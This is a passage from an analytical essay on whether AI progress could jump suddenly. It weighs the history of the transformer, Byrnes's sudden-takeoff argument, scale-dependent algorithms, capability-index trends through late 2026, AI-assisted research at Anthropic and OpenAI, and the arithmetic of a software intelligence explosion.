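Christiano agreed that transformers were a big deal but thought this was a bad guess about what would have happened. By 2017, researchers were already using attention with LSTMs. He asked whether the commenter was imagining that nobody picked up attention after 2014, or that everyone used it but nobody thought of letting a text attend to itself. Depending on the answer, he might agree about the consequences, but he saw little to learn from a history he found implausible.

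He agreed that takeoff would be very fast if researchers were using methods that stopped improving at 10²⁵ FLOP while they had 10³⁰ available, and a new method then brought a speed-up of more than tenfold. He thought this unlikely because fields tend to become more efficient and progress more smoothly as they grow. He also expected developers to have used up most of the possible increase in compute by the time AI is powerful enough for this to matter.

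Later estimates of the transformer's gain do not settle the dispute. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which they equate to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold over the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute, equivalent to three years of compute growth. One reader used the translation results in the 2017 paper to calculate gains ranging from none to more than 300-fold, depending on the method and the language. The higher estimates would make the transformer a sudden jump by the definition used here, but only compared with a plain LSTM. That baseline is unfair given Christiano's point about attention, since the best systems of early 2017 already had part of the new design.

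The commenter's claim that recurrent networks had no future now looks too strong. Since 2024, several developers have released large models in which most layers keep a running memory, much as a recurrent network does. But these models also use some attention layers, so they do not show that a purely recurrent GPT-3 would have worked.

### Small gains as an argument for a sudden takeoff

Steve Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, reads the small gains since 2018 as evidence for a sudden takeoff. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes two views of machine learning. In the first, people working on a given kind of system very quickly approach the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. In the second, many improvements remain that would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude, but finding them takes many thousands of person-years.

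Byrnes leans towards the first view. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and a well-tuned way of training it, better learning algorithms made training less than ten times more efficient between 2018 and early 2026. If such limited improvement is typical, the first competent version of a new kind of AI would already be close to its best. The next architecture would then start suddenly, and other developers and governments would not get years of weak prototypes as a warning.

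He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, and to arrive more suddenly, for two reasons. It would not get its abilities from training data, so nobody would have to spend years collecting better data. It would also need very little compute, so researchers could test ideas quickly. These are forecasts about a design that nobody has built, and the history of the transformer can't support them.

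Byrnes has doubts about the evidence too. He calls the accuracy of his estimate a big "if", and he doesn't consider the analogy between language models and a future design strong evidence either way. He mentions an analysis of image recognition that might point the other way but says he did not check it. Readers objected to an earlier version, and one listed many techniques in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Byrnes then raised his estimate of the gains from 3–5x to 10x.

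Another reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same measurements. If software improvements run out after modest gains, AI systems doing AI research would run out of them too, and takeoff would slow until developers had much more compute. Both conclusions can be true, because Byrnes is talking about how suddenly a new design arrives, while this reader is talking about how far it can improve afterwards.

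Neither argument shows how likely a new design is. One objection is that someone would already have found a much more powerful kind of AI if it existed. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. They show that crowded fields can overlook simple ideas, although neither brought a gain close to the one he expects from AI.

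In the 2021 debate, Carl Shulman said he expected progress to become extremely fast once AI improved its own software and hardware. He thought a forecast should count a huge jump from one new algorithm at just that moment as a second unlikely event on top of the first.

### Larger runs make better designs easier to find

The long delay that a jump requires may be hard to sustain. Forethought argues that a design whose advantage grows with compute also becomes easier to notice. Researchers compare new ideas with a well-tuned standard model, and a first attempt is usually badly tuned. Bad tuning can hide a real advantage at small scale, but the advantage becomes too big to hide as scale increases. Forethought's example is a transformer invented only in 2026 and implemented terribly. It might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, which would still be impossible to miss.

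This puts a rough limit on the jump. Suppose a poor first version delivers only a tenth of the full gain. With a ratio of 1.25 and a tie at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it breaks even with the old design at 10²². If people try such versions regularly, they will notice the design soon after that point, when the hidden gain is about tenfold, equivalent to 20 months of compute growth. The hidden gain can reach a hundredfold only if nobody tries the idea at the scales in between. The jump is larger when the early attempts are worse, because the design has to reach a larger scale before they beat the old one.

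The correction of the balance between model size and data fits this account. Byrnes notes that researchers found the mistake fairly soon after training runs became large enough for it to matter, and that the search was expensive because it required many large runs. But this is an easy case, since correcting a ratio does not require a new design.

Forethought also argues that each new level of compute may open up improvements that were useless or invisible before, and that past improvements may be a poor guide to future ones. At 10³² FLOP, researchers might find many algorithms that are out of reach at 10²⁷. Forethought supports this with an analogy to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. The analogy is weak evidence about training algorithms, and Forethought itself calls the overall effect uncertain. This possibility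 still weakens the argument from the record of components, because researchers keep moving to scales where no record exists.

Forethought concludes that limiting research on algorithms while training runs keep growing would be less effective than people assume, because the larger runs would reveal the better designs anyway.

### Trial runs at intermediate scales

A developer who found a new design would scale it up from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP in steps. In the example, trial runs at 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would show gains of 3, 10 and 32, and together they would use only about 1% of the final run's compute.

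The developer would get more warning from the trials than anyone else. If the developer kept them secret, outsiders would see the whole gain at once. Because the trials cost little compared with the final run, they would probably delay that run by months, not years.

They would also give an uncertain forecast. Suppose the developer measures the gain at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, and one measurement is too high by a factor of 1.2 while the other is too low by the same factor. If the true gain at 10²⁶ FLOP is 100, extending the trend predicts about 40 or about 250, depending on which measurement was too high. Gundlach and colleagues had the same problem in their extrapolation for 2023. When they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% and kept the other fitted constants fixed, the total gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

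Small organizations would have trouble giving early warning of a jump. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post by a member of a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past advances could not simply be scaled up from small versions and took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The post argues that this makes it harder for AI to improve quickly through software alone. The need for compute also means that the few companies with enough of it would be the first to know about such an advance.

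### Code and chips tuned to transformers

A new architecture's code would be slow at first, whereas engineers have spent years optimizing attention for each generation of chips. Byrnes suspects that recent chips suit transformers better than older ones did, in ways their peak speed does not fully reflect.

He guesses that careful optimization can make a hasty first implementation as much as 20 times faster, and that a speedup of about 3 times may still be left to gain many months later. One reader thought 20 was far too high, because large training runs between 2019 and 2025 all reached 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed. But those figures come from mature transformer code, so they are weak evidence of how efficiently the first program for an unfamiliar design would run.

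Slow code shrinks a jump only by a fixed factor. If the new design runs ten times slower per operation, a tenfold gain in FLOP saves no time, so the example design would look pointless at 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁶, where the gain is a hundredfold, it would still reach a given loss in a tenth of the time. Engineers would recover the remaining factor of ten over the following months as they improved the code, which would spread out part of the jump. Slow code might also delay the discovery, which would make the jump larger.

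### Replacing only some of the layers

Developers can also introduce a new design a few layers at a time, as they have with the running-memory layers in many models of 2026. They learn how the new layers behave in large models and write fast code for them while the remaining attention layers compensate for the new layers' weaknesses. If the results disappoint, they can return to the earlier design, as MiniMax did. Most of the gain may arrive before anyone removes the last attention layer. Attention itself first spread this way, as an addition to recurrent networks.

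However, some gains appear only at the end of such a process. If three of every four layers stop comparing each token with all earlier ones, the number of comparisons falls to a quarter but still grows with the square of the text's length. Only replacing the remaining attention layers changes how the computation grows. For very long texts, that last step would cut the remaining computation by a much larger factor than the earlier factor of four.

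Developers can also replace parts gradually only if each new part fits into the old model. A running-memory layer can replace an attention layer because its input and output have the same width. A system that does not process text through a stack of blocks, or does not learn by predicting the next token, has no layer that developers could swap into a transformer. Byrnes expects a design of this kind, which developers would have to adopt whole.

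## Whether AI capabilities jumped while the architecture changed slowly

AI capabilities began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and progress probably sped up again in 2026. Throughout, the transformer block kept changing one part at a time. The closest thing to a sudden jump came from a new way of training existing models, so slow change in the architecture did not guarantee smooth progress.

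### The record since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so researchers can compare models from different years. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record scores of ordinary and reasoning models. The record rose by 6 points a year among ordinary models and by 14 among reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. It is trained to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and comes after the usual training on text. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models in September 2024.

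OpenAI's best score rose from 129 in August 2024 (GPT-4o) to 137 in September (o1-mini) and 143 in December (o1). At 6 points a year, these two gains would have taken about 15 and 12 months, but both came within four months. The jump was smaller for the field as a whole, because Anthropic had reached 134 in October with an ordinary model. Still, o1 scored about 8 points above the trend line for ordinary models, which put it well over a year ahead.

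Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the index, the length of tasks that models can complete, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a programming test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a one-off rise when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not clearly show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

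WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. But it has only one year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on other kinds of work may have been steadier.

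### Equal loss, different capability

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining loss, measured after training on text and before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warned that this loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. The examples below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The scores are on Anthropic's own version of the index.

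| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

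A component like SwiGLU improves a model by lowering its pretraining loss, so it cannot explain why models with equal loss differ in capability. Other components may have improved capabilities indirectly. For example, reinforcement learning requires a model to generate enormous numbers of answers, and smaller key-value caches reduce the memory this takes.

Lower pretraining loss still matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that when pretraining loss stays the same, the index score of open-weight reasoning models rises 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from outside pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

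Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

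"Algorithmic progress" usually covers anything that gets more capability from the same compute, including reinforcement learning and often better data. McCandlish's statement does not divide the gain among these sources, so it is not evidence that transformer blocks improved. Even within pretraining, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a larger gain from data than from model recipes, at small scale.

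### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen by 15.7 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, they rose 4.3 times as fast, at a rate of 67.4 points a year.

The result depends on how one interprets a very short data series. The two models scored about 153 and 161 on Anthropic's chart, and an 8-point gain had previously taken about six months. If the faster period starts at Opus 4.5 instead, the speed-up is only 1.9-fold. Under any of these interpretations, the advance amounted to months of progress rather than years.

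A larger training run could explain why Mythos Preview was above the earlier capability trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on that trend, as one would expect if Mythos Preview was simply a bigger model. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is roughly in line with the long-run growth in training compute. Anthropic has since said that outsiders usually overestimate its compute.

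Measurement error probably accounts for a few of the 8 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Opus 4.6 on the public index runs from 153.3 to 156.6, and intervals for stronger models are wider. Anthropic's version also includes internal benchmarks, and its developers may have worked harder to raise scores on those.

Help from AI is the least likely cause in this case. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human work done when only weaker models were available. It did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

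### Twice as fast again, or one laboratory catching up

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

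*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. If later adoption explains the delay, each company sped up once, and coding agents need not have caused the second break.

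dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a single step at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. METR had argued only against a step with no change of slope. With so few models, the data cannot separate these accounts.

Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above both the previous public record of 169 and the earlier trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. The new record therefore came about five months earlier than the trend line predicted, but was at the upper limit of the interval.

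The record rose at about 27 points a year measured from Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June, and at about 22 measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April. Both rates are well above 14 points a year, which suggests a steeper slope more than a single jump. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days, so Anthropic did not get far ahead among released models. Unreleased models may be further along. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include an internal model from November that scores clearly higher than Fable 5.2.

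### A sharp turn in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining losses show a much sharper break. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's losses in November and argued that developers should track this measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

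The rate before this apparent jump was unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the stages after pretraining. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how it was measured.

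The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human research can explain the turn. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of improvements at once and used computing power it already had. The same combination of delay and unused compute could make a new architecture arrive suddenly, but this explanation doesn't need one, because many small improvements can produce a large step when a developer applies them together.

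Capability indexes showed no comparable break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model with worse pretraining can partly compensate by reasoning for longer, so a sudden fall in loss need not bring an equally sudden rise in test scores.

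### Agents that find small improvements

Automated research could also make small steps arrive quickly. In an earlier example, twelve efficiency gains of 1.2 times each, spread over three years, equaled 19 months of growth in compute, and no quarter stood out. If AI agents found one such gain a week, the same progress would take about three months. The true total would be smaller, because gains measured for individual components have not fully multiplied when combined.

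Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the transformer and mixture of experts as rare ideas that arrive years apart. It describes the progress between them as mostly incremental work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and argues that agents suit this work. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing the code's correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

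The 52-fold figure would not carry over to a frontier training run. If the number of operations stayed the same, the original code must have used less than 2% of the chip's capacity. Code for large training runs typically uses 30% to 55%, so better use of the chip could make it only two to three times faster.

Agents have also designed their own experiments. An Anthropic study tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Many changes to the transformer have similarly failed in new settings.

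### Better software on the same chips

If AI systems did all the research on AI software, each improvement would let the same chips do more research, which would bring further improvements. A software intelligence explosion is the case in which this loop keeps accelerating without additional hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of the process depend on one ratio:

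r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, but diminishing returns make each doubling take longer if r is below 1.

Scale-dependent gains can make r look too high. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain exists only because the company used more compute. If compute stayed at the 2025 level, as it roughly would during a software explosion, the new methods might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

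If research inputs doubled that year, r would be about 1.7 by the usual calculation and 1.3 by the corrected one. Davidson considers the correction small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The correction would still matter if r were close to 1, since it would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9.

The main objection to a rapid explosion is that experiments also need chips. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output from using Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the true figure was lower. It also estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, because researchers must test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that reaching twofold would take about ten times as much help from AI. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold increase in researchers'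 output would speed up progress about 1.75 times, so the two disagree about how much the need for chips limits progress.

The limit affects some components much more than others. By Barnett's count, 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for about a million sets of experiments like those in the original work on rotary positions, but only about 600 like DeepSeek's on latent attention. Agents could therefore work very quickly through changes that need little compute to test, but a design whose advantage appears only in large models would still have to wait for large experiments, however many agents were available.
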